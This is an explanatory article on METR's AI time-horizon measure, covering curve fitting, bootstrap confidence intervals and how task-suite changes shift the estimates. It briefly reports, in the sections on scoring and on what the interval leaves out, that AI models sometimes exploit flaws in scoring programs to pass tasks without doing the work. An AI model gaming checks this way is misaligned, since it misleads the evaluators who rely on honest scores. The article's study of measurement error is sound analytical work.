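# Uncertainty in AI time-horizon estimates: confidence intervals, task choice and curve fitting

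## What is a time horizon, and how is it calculated?

A time horizon measures an AI model's ability in human working time. The 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has an estimated 50% chance of completing. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The 80% time horizon uses an estimated 80% chance instead. It is shorter because AI models succeed more often on shorter tasks.

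The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025) because ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions scored in per cent, are hard to compare over time. The best AI models soon reach the top of the scale, and percentages on different benchmarks have no common unit, so these scores cannot place GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, on the same line as an AI model from 2025. The time horizon uses the time humans need for a task as the common unit.

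Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with the idea of using human time in this way. For the statistics, they drew on item response theory, a method from human testing that uses test results to estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. METR's method instead takes a task's difficulty from the human time, before any AI model has tried it, and estimates only how the AI model's success falls as human time rises.

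### What the number does not mean

A time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI model works on them. AI models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's web page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They take fewer actions, often write a program in one go and need to look up less. A group of short tasks also does not count as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up.

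A 50% time horizon of two hours also doesn't mean that the AI model can do every task shorter than that. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first task suite, TH1.0. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% therefore reflects a mixture of tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, plus some chance variation between runs.

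The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ greatly. The people timed on each task had no prior knowledge of the project, like a new employee or freelance contractor. Someone who had worked on the same code for a year might need far less time.

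### Tasks, human times and runs

The calculation starts from a task suite. TH1.1, which METR (2026) released in January of that year, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. They come from three collections:

- **SWAA** (software atomic actions), 66 tasks: single steps in a software developer's work, with human times of 1 to 30 seconds. One asks which of four files is a shell script.
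- **HCAST**, 157 tasks: a varied collection of software tasks, from about a minute to 30 hours. In one nine-minute task the AI model has to find and repair a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. Another, of 56 minutes, calls for a script that converts data files by rules which the AI model must infer from examples.
- **RE-Bench**, 5 tasks: research engineering problems in machine learning, all with a human time of eight hours.

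The TH2 release of November 2026 added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the release.

METR then assigns each task a human completion time. If skilled people have been timed completing the task, METR uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts (for example, two hours if one attempt took one hour and another took four). For the other tasks, it relies mainly on an expert's estimate.

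Next, the AI model attempts each task several times. Kwa and colleagues made eight runs per task, and METR's page of current figures lists six runs per task. In each run, the model works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. The run ends when the model finishes or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process.

METR scores every run as a success or a failure. Many tasks have a right answer, but others are scored on a continuous scale, such as the speed of a program, so METR sets a threshold for success. For HCAST, the threshold is the target score that the human baseliners had to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the AI model exploited a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore them where necessary. The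 model's success rate on each task is the fraction of its runs that succeeded, for example three out of six.

### The fit

METR draws a smooth curve through these success rates. The equation of the success curve is

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

with these symbols:

- p is the probability that the AI model succeeds in a run at the task.
- t is the human time of the task.
- h is the AI model's 50% time horizon.
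- β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer.
- log is the natural logarithm.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), or one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For shorter tasks their difference is positive and p rises towards 1, and for longer tasks p falls towards 0.

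The same equation is easier to grasp in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Each doubling of the human time divides the odds of success by 2^β, so with a slope β of 1, a task twice as long has half the odds.

To find h and β, METR looks for the pair of values under which the observed results are most probable. It maximises the sum, over all tasks, of

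w × [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

Here S is the AI model's observed success rate on the task, and w is the task's weight. The term in brackets is greatest when p equals S, and it becomes strongly negative when the curve gives a probability near 1 to an outcome that did not occur. METR fits each AI model separately, so one model's results don't affect another's horizon.

The weight w of each task is one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of 16 near-identical tasks therefore has a weight of 1/4, and the family counts four times as much as a task that stands alone, instead of sixteen times as much without the weighting. METR wrote in a March 2026 post on the assumptions behind its figures that families range from 1 to 20 tasks.

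Once h and β are known, the horizon at any other success level follows by solving the odds equation for t:

horizon at success level p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 50%, the bracketed term is 1, so the time horizon is h. For p = 80%, the term is 1/4, so the time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The two horizons are further apart when the slope β is shallower.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 on the original suite. It equates a slope of 0.25 with a 1.28-fold change in the odds per doubling of task length, which implies base-2 logarithms. The formula above uses natural logarithms, so the equivalent slope is about 0.87, which makes the 80% time horizon about a fifth of the 50% one. Kwa and colleagues likewise found that the 80% horizons of their AI models were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

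### A worked example

In this invented example, an AI model attempts five tasks ten times each. Each task is the only one in its family, so all the weights are 1. The model succeeds in nine of its ten runs on a 20-minute task, and in seven, five, three and one on tasks of 1, 3, 9 and 27 hours respectively.

Each task is three times as long as the one before, and the success rates are symmetrical about the middle task, with 90% mirroring 10% and 70% mirroring 30%. The best value of h is therefore 3 hours. The table compares three candidate values for the slope.

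| Human time | Observed success | Curve with β = 0.5 | Curve with β = 0.92 | Curve with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 90% | 75% | 88% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 70% | 63% | 73% | 90% |
| 3 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours | 30% | 37% | 27% | 10% |
| 27 hours | 10% | 25% | 12% | 1% |
| Sum to maximise | | −2.73 | −2.57 | −3.13 |

A slope of 0.5 makes the curve too flat, so it predicts 25% success on the 27-hour task, where the AI model achieved 10%. A slope of 2 is too steep. The sum is greatest at β = 0.92, where the curve is within about three percentage points of every observation.

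The 50% time horizon is then 3 hours. The 80% time horizon is 3 hours × (1/4)^(1/0.92), or 3 hours × 0.22, which is 40 minutes. None of the five tasks was 40 minutes long, so this figure comes from the curve between the observations at 20 minutes and 1 hour.

Real data are less tidy, so the fitted curve can lie some distance from the observations nearest to the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded in about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours but had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes. At the time, the suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, and the model's failures on all of them pulled the whole curve down.

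### METR's published figures

Kwa and colleagues put the 50% time horizon of GPT-2 at 2 seconds. The table below starts with GPT-4. METR published the first four estimates with TH1.1. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, took the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 from METR's page. The rough value for Claude Mythos Preview appears in Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The most recent figure, for GPT-6 Astra, comes from the November 2026 update, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats it from the news site The Information.

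| AI model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
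| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | roughly 16 hours | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | — |

The confidence intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeats the fit many times on resampled task families, tasks and runs. They have widened as the horizons have grown. For GPT-4 the upper end is about four times the lower end, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it is thirteen times.

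The rows in the table are not strictly comparable. In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its fitting procedure, an extra term that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. The four oldest estimates predate it, but the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 includes it. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on TH1.1. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is rounded and secondhand, so it indicates only the order of magnitude.

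### Where choices and errors enter

METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its results. It uses about 230 tasks to represent all work that takes people between one second and 30 hours, and a different selection would have produced different horizons.

Chance affects the results of the runs, since six or eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The results also depend on the software around the AI model. When METR moved to a new testing system for TH1.1, it compared five AI models on both systems and found that GPT-4o and o3 had done significantly better on the old one.

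ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that METR's fit treats human times as exact. Some of these times are based on a few attempts, and others are estimates.

METR also chose the curve's equation, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI model by the same amount, whether from 2 minutes to 4 or from 5 hours to 10. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for the AI models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR's equation implies.

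Finally, the scoring rules determine which runs count as successes. Some successes become failures if the threshold on a continuously scored task is raised, or if runs in which an AI model reached the target by exploiting the scoring program are treated more strictly.

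## How is the confidence interval built, and what does it cover?

METR's intervals show how strongly a time horizon depends on the particular tasks in the suite. Measuring this directly would require building many new suites and testing the AI model on each, which is impractical. Instead, METR imitates new suites by drawing at random from the tasks it already has, a method called the bootstrap.

### The hierarchical bootstrap

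METR's version is hierarchical because it draws families first, then tasks, then runs. For one AI model on TH1.1, which has about 80 families, the steps are:

1. Draw 80 families at random from the 80, with replacement. Some families come up twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Within each drawn family, draw as many tasks as the family has, again with replacement.
3. For each drawn task, draw as many runs as the AI model made. Six runs with four successes might become six runs with five.
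4. Recompute the task weights, fit the success curve to this resample and record its 50% time horizon.
5. Repeat many times. Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 resamples.
6. Sort the recorded horizons. The 2.5th percentile, which 2.5% of them fall below, is the lower end of the 95% interval, and the 97.5th percentile is the upper end.

Each family has a 37% chance of being left out of a given resample, so a typical resample contains about 50 of the 80 families. METR draws families before tasks so that whole families can be left out. If it drew tasks one by one, almost every resample would include some tasks from any large family, and the interval would reflect little of how the estimate would have changed if METR had never built that family.

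According to its March 2026 post, METR runs the whole procedure separately for each AI model. Reproducing the full analysis takes roughly 300,000 fits, most of them for the intervals, which is one reason METR has kept a simple two-parameter curve.

### Why the upper end stretches

In this invented example, a suite has eight tasks, each in its own family. Four of the tasks take a person one hour, and the AI model succeeds in nine of its ten runs on each. The other four take eight hours. The AI model always succeeds on two of these and always fails on the other two.

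With only two task lengths, the fitted curve passes exactly through the average success rate at each length. The success rate is 90% at one hour (odds of 9) and 50% at eight hours (odds of 1), so the 50% time horizon is eight hours.

Now suppose a resample leaves out one of the failed tasks and includes a solved one twice. The average success rate at eight hours rises to 75%, or odds of 3, so the odds fall only from 9 to 3 between one hour and eight hours. On METR's curve, it takes another eightfold increase in human time for the odds to fall by another factor of three, to 1. The horizon of this resample is therefore 64 hours, although no task in the suite is longer than eight.

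The table shows the horizon for different draws of the eight-hour tasks, ignoring the redrawing of runs.

| Eight-hour tasks in the resample | Success rate at eight hours | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Half solved, half failed (as in the real data) | 50% | 8 hours |
| Three solved, one failed | 75% | 64 hours |
| One solved, three failed | 25% | 4 hours |
| Solved tasks only | 100% | no finite value |
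| Failed tasks only | 0% | just over 1 hour |

One extra success multiplies the horizon by eight, but one extra failure only halves it. The good results on one-hour tasks keep the estimate from falling much lower. Only the failures on long tasks limit how high it can go, and about 10% of resamples include neither failed task, which makes the estimate infinite. Because the interval leaves out only the top 2.5% of estimates, it runs from about one hour to infinity.

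METR's suite is much larger, but the same thing happens when an AI model fails only a few of the longest tasks. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task in TH1.1. Lee quotes David Rein of METR on this result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

### What the interval means

In a January 2026 post for METR, Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original paper, explained how to read the intervals, using Claude Opus 4.5 as an example. On TH1.0, the model had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In 2.5% of resamples, the randomly drawn tasks were hard enough to put the horizon below 1 hour 49 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the "true" figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

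Nguyen and Fithian define the true 50% time horizon in terms of the whole task distribution from which METR's tasks come. It is the human completion time at which the AI model's average success rate, over all tasks of that length in the distribution, equals one half. A method for building 95% intervals is sound if, over many suites drawn from the distribution, 95% of its intervals contain that value.

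However, METR did not draw its tasks at random from a defined population. Kwa says in the same post that METR mostly builds tasks that AI models cannot do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. This could bias the selection, even though METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and AI models. When METR released TH1.1, it said that the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for choosing them. The interval therefore covers random variation in the choice of tasks like the present ones, but not a change in the kind of task that METR builds.

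### What the interval leaves out

The bootstrap reflects only variation between resamples. An error that affects every task equally is present in all 10,000 fits, so it moves the interval without widening it relative to the estimate. For example, if all human times were 30% too long, the estimate and both ends of the interval would be 30% too high.

The interval doesn't cover uncertainty about the choice of curve, because every resample uses the same equation. When METR tried a range of other curves, the horizon estimates generally stayed inside its intervals. But Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible fits moved the horizons of some AI models in the 2-to-15-minute range outside METR's 95% intervals.

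The bootstrap captures only part of the error in human times. Random errors add scatter to the results, and resampling the tasks picks up some of it. But the bootstrap never draws a new human time for a task, and it can't reveal a bias that all the resamples share. When ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and included the uncertainty in human times, the intervals widened by 14%. If the added error is independent of the one METR already reports, their squares add, so a 14% widening implies that the added error is a little over half as large.

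Scoring decisions also stay fixed across resamples. If a reviewer wrongly accepts a run that exploited the scoring program, that run counts as a success in every resample that includes it.

The interval also doesn't account for how well the tasks represent real work, because resampling software tasks can't show how time horizons differ for other kinds of work. These differences can be far larger than the interval itself. According to Kwa, METR's follow-up study found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because AI models perceive the screen poorly.

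### Why more tasks help more than more runs

Repeating the runs is the easiest way to collect more data, but it barely narrows the interval, because runs at the same task tend to end the same way. If an AI model had an independent 50% chance of success in each run, six runs would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. But GPT-5's runs all had the same outcome on about two-thirds of the tasks close to its horizon.

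Nguyen and Fithian measured this agreement across all the AI models and tasks in their data. If METR's curves were right and the runs were independent, all of an AI model's runs at a task would have the same result for about 60% of model-task pairs. That share is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given AI model. In the data, the share was 83%. Two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI model, and a seventh run at either adds little information to the first six.

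A formula separates the two sources of chance. For tasks of similar length, the variance of the average success rate is

(B + W/r)/n

with these symbols:

- n is the number of tasks.
- r is the number of runs per task.
- B is the variance of the success probability from task to task.
- W is the average variance from run to run at the same task.

More runs shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both.

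As a rough approximation of GPT-5's pattern, suppose that a third of the tasks have a success probability of 1, a third have 0 and a third have 0.5. Then B is 1/6 and W is 1/12. The standard error in the table is the square root of the variance.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error of the success rate | Resulting 95% interval for the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 13.4 points | factor of 3.4 each way |
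| 10 | 60 | 600 | 13.0 points | factor of 3.2 each way |
| 20 | 6 | 120 | 9.5 points | factor of 2.4 each way |

Increasing the number of runs tenfold reduces the standard error by 4%, while doubling the number of tasks reduces it by 29%. Treating the 60 runs in the first row as independent would give a standard error of 6.5 points, about half the correct value.

The last column follows from the slope of the success curve. Near the horizon, the success rate falls by β/4 for each unit of the natural logarithm of human time. With β at 0.87, that is about 15 percentage points per doubling. In the first row, 1.96 standard errors is 26 percentage points, which shifts the horizon by about 1.7 doublings. METR's fit also uses shorter and longer tasks, so its intervals can be narrower than these.

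The calculation assumes that the tasks are unrelated. Tasks in the same family are related, so ten more tasks in an existing family would help less than ten tasks in new families. For an AI model with a horizon of several hours, adding tasks that take a few minutes would hardly narrow the upper end of the confidence interval, because the model would succeed on nearly all of them whether its horizon was five hours or fifty.

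### How long tasks narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5

METR's change of task suite in January 2026 is a real example. TH1.1 has 34% more tasks than TH1.0, but the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer more than doubled, from 14 to 31. The table gives METR's estimates and 95% intervals, in minutes, for three AI models.

| AI model | TH1.0 | TH1.1 | Upper end divided by lower end |
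|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | from 11.5 to 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | 4.1 on both |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | from 3.4 to 3.3 |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. On a logarithmic scale, the whole interval narrowed by 40%. Errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so the growth of the whole suite would explain a narrowing of only 14%, while the growth in long tasks would explain 33%. The intervals for GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly narrowed, as one would expect if the added long tasks caused most of the narrowing for Opus 4.5.

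Adding long tasks in TH1.1 narrowed the interval by reducing the error that the bootstrap measures, but it also made the result depend more on estimated human times, whose errors the bootstrap largely misses. METR had timed people successfully on 6 of the 14 long tasks in TH1.0 but on only 5 of the 31 in TH1.1, and used estimated times for the rest.

### Comparing two AI models

The intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.1 overlap for most of their length, but the data may still separate the two models. All AI models take the same tasks, so if METR happened to choose easy ones, every horizon comes out too high. Much of the error cancels when one horizon is divided by the other.

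The size of the effect depends on the correlation between the errors. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two log horizons and ρ is their correlation, the standard error of the difference is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

Kwa and colleagues found that AI models tend to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. This can serve as a rough stand-in for the correlation between errors in the models' horizon estimates, though the two aren't the same.

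The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 1.5 times the one for GPT-5. If the errors were independent, the 95% interval for this ratio would run from about 0.5 to 4.1. With a correlation of 0.73, it runs from about 0.9 to 2.5. This narrower interval still includes 1, so the figures don't quite establish that Claude Opus 4.5 has the longer horizon. Kwa similarly says that the error bars for comparisons are "a bit smaller", but that it makes little sense to care whether an AI model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

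A proper comparison of two AI models would draw the same task families and tasks for both in each resample and record the ratio of their horizons. The published intervals can't provide this comparison because METR resamples each model separately.

METR used a paired comparison for its old and new testing systems, Vivaria and Inspect. The horizon of o3 was 94 minutes on Vivaria (49 to 171) and 78 minutes on Inspect (39 to 150). Comparing o3's scores task by task showed that the difference was significant, although it looks negligible from the intervals alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed more, rising from 122 minutes on Vivaria to 164 on Inspect, but the paired test showed no significant difference in its scores.

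### Are the intervals too wide?

Some critics of METR's chart say the intervals are too wide to distinguish AI models whose abilities plainly differ. They also call the presentation misleading because the chart cut off the upper end of the bar for Claude Opus 4.6, the part with the most uncertainty. They think METR should have added many more long tasks.

The 95% level is only a convention. A 68% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 would run from roughly 3 hours 40 minutes to 7 hours 45 minutes, compared with 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes at 95%. The narrower interval would look more precise on the chart, but the data would be no more informative, and the interval would miss the true value about one time in three.

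The better answer is that the bars include error from the chance selection of tasks, which mostly cancels when AI models are compared, and that they were never meant for such comparisons. That weakens the first complaint, particularly for models released years apart, but not for models released close together, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also supports the complaint about presentation, because separate bars don't show how much of the error is shared. Lee points out that readers of METR's page had to hover over the point for Claude Opus 4.6 to learn that its interval reached 66 hours.

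METR agrees that it needs more long tasks, but Kwa says building tasks and timing people on them are both very expensive.

### Other ways to build an interval

An analyst can build an interval without METR's curve by estimating the success rate at each human time from tasks of similar length alone. The interval is the range of human times at which the data don't rule out a 50% success rate. It is usually wider than METR's, because very short and very long tasks no longer help locate where the success rate crosses 50%. The method can also fail where tasks are scarce. When METR tried a similar local regression on Claude Opus 4.6's results and added artificial noise to the human times, the fitted line sometimes never crossed 50%.

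Clustered standard errors replace the resampling with a formula. For a weighted average success rate S̄, the formula is

SE² = Σ_F (Σ_{i in F} w_i(S_i − S̄))² / (Σ_i w_i)²

where F runs over the families, and S_i and w_i are the success rate and the weight of task i. The deviations within a family are added before squaring. If four tasks of equal weight are all 0.3 above the average, they contribute 1.2², or 1.44, to the numerator. Treated as unrelated, they would contribute 4 × 0.3², or 0.36.

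Nguyen and Fithian use family-clustered intervals to compare how well different curves predict the results. The same approach would work for the log horizon and would be much faster than 10,000 fits, but its usual form gives an interval that is symmetric on the logarithmic scale. That would hide the asymmetry in METR's bootstrap interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which runs from about two-fifths of the estimate to five and a half times the estimate.

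A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown quantities before the results are seen, and updates it with the data. Given the assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the horizon lies in the resulting 95% interval. The analyst can also treat the human times as unknown, so that errors in them widen the interval automatically. The weakness is that the prior matters most where data are scarce. If an AI model solves nearly all the long tasks, the upper end of its interval depends largely on what the analyst assumed about the slope. METR lists a fully Bayesian fit among the reasonable changes that were not feasible for its March 2026 post.

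### Does the 95% interval contain the true value 95% of the time?

A simulation could estimate how often METR's interval contains the true horizon, for an assumed task distribution. An analyst would invent a large population of tasks with a known horizon, draw thousands of task suites from it, compute METR's interval for each suite, and count how many intervals contain the known value. METR's posts on its intervals and their limits don't report such a test.

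The interval could be too narrow or too wide. It may be too narrow because the bootstrap works best with many families, and only a few have tasks near the horizon of a leading AI model. For a simple average over ten families with normally distributed errors, a correct interval would be about 20% wider than the bootstrap's. But redrawing the runs makes the interval slightly too wide, because the observed success rates already contain the chance variation between runs and redrawing adds it a second time.

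Comparing estimates from the TH1.0 and TH1.1 task suites gives a crude check on the intervals. METR lists seven AI models with estimates on both, and six of the new estimates lie inside the old intervals. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is just below the old interval's lower end of 4.0 minutes.

Six out of seven is only weak support for the 95% intervals, because the test was lenient. About two-thirds of the tasks in TH1.1 came from TH1.0, some of them with changes, so the new estimates should have stayed closer to the old ones than estimates from an entirely new suite would have. The seven results also share errors, so they amount to far fewer than seven independent trials. The miss for GPT-4 may mean the interval was too narrow or, as METR suspects, that the new tasks were of a different kind.

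## How much does the number change when the tasks change?

Revisions of METR's task suite mix two kinds of change, and either can move the time horizon. One is picking other tasks of the same kind, which shifts the horizon by chance. The 95% interval covers these shifts. The other is picking a different kind of task, such as bookkeeping or software projects with vague instructions, and the interval doesn't bound how far this could move the horizon.

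### From TH1.0 to TH1.1

The January 2026 revision, TH1.1, shows how an ordinary change of tasks can affect the estimate. METR added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and revised 53. The added tasks all came from HCAST and passed METR's quality checks after the original study. Of the revised tasks, 27 received a new definition, 13 a new human completion time and 13 both. METR removed or revised most of these tasks because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an AI model could easily exploit the task. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 (45%) are unchanged from the original set.

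METR's comparison lists seven AI models with estimates on both suites. The horizons in the table are in minutes.

| AI model | TH1.0 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

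The median change, ignoring direction, is 29%. That is small compared with the confidence intervals, which span a factor of two each way, but larger than many of the differences between models that people read off the chart. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March version on TH1.0, but the two are practically equal on TH1.1. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 2.1 times GPT-5's to 1.5 times.

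The time horizons of both versions of GPT-4 fell, while those of all five stronger AI models rose. This pattern would make sense if the new tasks of a few minutes were harder for AI models than the old ones of the same length, and the new tasks of several hours were easier. If the new tasks had been harder at every length, all seven horizons should have fallen. Seven results are too few to establish this explanation, particularly since the two versions of GPT-4 are closely related and tend to fail at the same tasks.

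The pattern fits METR's view that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. METR considers TH1.1 the better suite and accepts that the quantity it estimates has shifted a little. The shift also makes progress look faster, with a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days instead of 165.

### Tasks or testing software?

In the same release, METR also switched testing systems, from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. That switch could have caused some of the movement. To separate the two effects, METR ran three AI models on both task suites and both systems. The table gives their 50% time horizons in minutes.

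| AI model | TH1.0 tasks on Vivaria | TH1.0 tasks on Inspect | TH1.1 tasks on Vivaria | TH1.1 tasks on Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

With the software held constant, the new tasks lowered the horizon of the weaker GPT-4o, hardly changed that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and raised that of the stronger o3. This was true on both systems. The 35% fall for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 can't be due to Inspect either, because METR tested that model on the new tasks with Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew it.

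The size of the task effect is less certain. Changing the tasks raised o3's time-horizon estimate by 23% on Vivaria and 53% on Inspect. Most of that discrepancy comes from the old tasks, on which o3 did significantly worse with Inspect. On the new tasks, the estimates from the two systems are within 3% of each other.

METR also compared the systems task by task, using the old suite. The average score was higher on Vivaria for 51 tasks and on Inspect for 31, but the difference was statistically significant for only three. METR examined the tasks with the largest differences and found no systematic pattern. It attributes the changes in the published horizons mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and only a small share to the software.

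### Public and private tasks

METR keeps most of its tasks secret, because an AI model that has seen a task and its solution during training may recall the answer instead of working it out. The exceptions are 1 of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all 5 RE-Bench tasks, which together make up 15% of TH1.1. Their publishers ask AI companies not to train on them, but METR can't enforce this.

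In March 2026 METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, some up and some down. If models had commonly memorised the published solutions, most horizons should have fallen.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its 50% time horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. To find the cause, METR compared the model's success rates with those of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, on the public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always solve.

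| Public task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST: a local research question | 0% | 0% |
| HCAST: finding a formula that fits given data | 0% | 83% |
| RE-Bench: training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: solving programming contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: a small experiment on scaling laws | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

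Across the four RE-Bench tasks in the table, the average success rate rose from 25% to almost 97%. Five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or longer come from RE-Bench, so better results on a few of them can raise the success curve for long tasks.

METR asked Anthropic, the maker of both AI models, whether it had trained on these tasks, and Anthropic said that it had not trained on any of the public ones. METR's simple checks gave no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised information about RE-Bench. Real skill could also explain the scores. RE-Bench tasks ask for the best possible result on some measure, such as the speed of a program, and Claude Opus 4.6 also does particularly well at this kind of optimisation in Anthropic's own tests. METR concludes that the scores look legitimate and that the fall shows how much a few tasks can matter.

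That conclusion is reasonable, although it rests partly on the company's word and on checks that METR calls simple. The comparison also can't distinguish the effect of leaked answers from that of skill at optimisation. Every RE-Bench task is public, so removing the public tasks removes this whole type of work from the suite. Removing only the 28 public HCAST tasks would be a better test for leaks, since many private HCAST tasks would remain for comparison.

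The figure of 7 hours 11 minutes is within the model's 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, but a reader who saw only the 12-hour estimate would not know how much it depends on a few tasks.

Some larger changes to the suite matter much less. METR found that the horizons moved by less than 10% when it dropped all 66 SWAA tasks, and also when it removed the family weights. How much a task affects the estimate depends largely on how difficult it is relative to the AI model's ability. Recent AI models, whatever their horizons, succeed at nearly all of the very short SWAA tasks. For GPT-2, which has a horizon of seconds, these tasks are nearly the only useful evidence. Kwa says in his January 2026 post for METR that the error bars would be extremely wide without them.

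### Did 14 tasks decide the results of 2025?

The best-known criticism of the task suite is that a few tasks have this much influence. *How to game the METR plot* says that the leading AI models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that TH1.0 had only 14 tasks of that length. It argues that investors, researchers and forecasters concluded far too much from so few data points.

The author adds that AI companies could raise their models' time horizons without making them much better at anything else. The HCAST paper describes the topic of every task, and most tasks that take about 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity contests or machine learning exercises. A company could buy or generate training material on these topics, and it might do so for ordinary commercial reasons unrelated to METR. OpenAI has openly aimed its Codex programming models at both skills.

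Task choice may instead have lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. It failed six tasks of two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, and the author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training it in a skill that could help attackers. If so, its horizon of 59 minutes partly reflects a weakness in cybersecurity, which the fit treated as difficulty with long tasks. METR acknowledged in its March 2026 post that the types of task that happen to be common at a given length have a lot of influence on the results.

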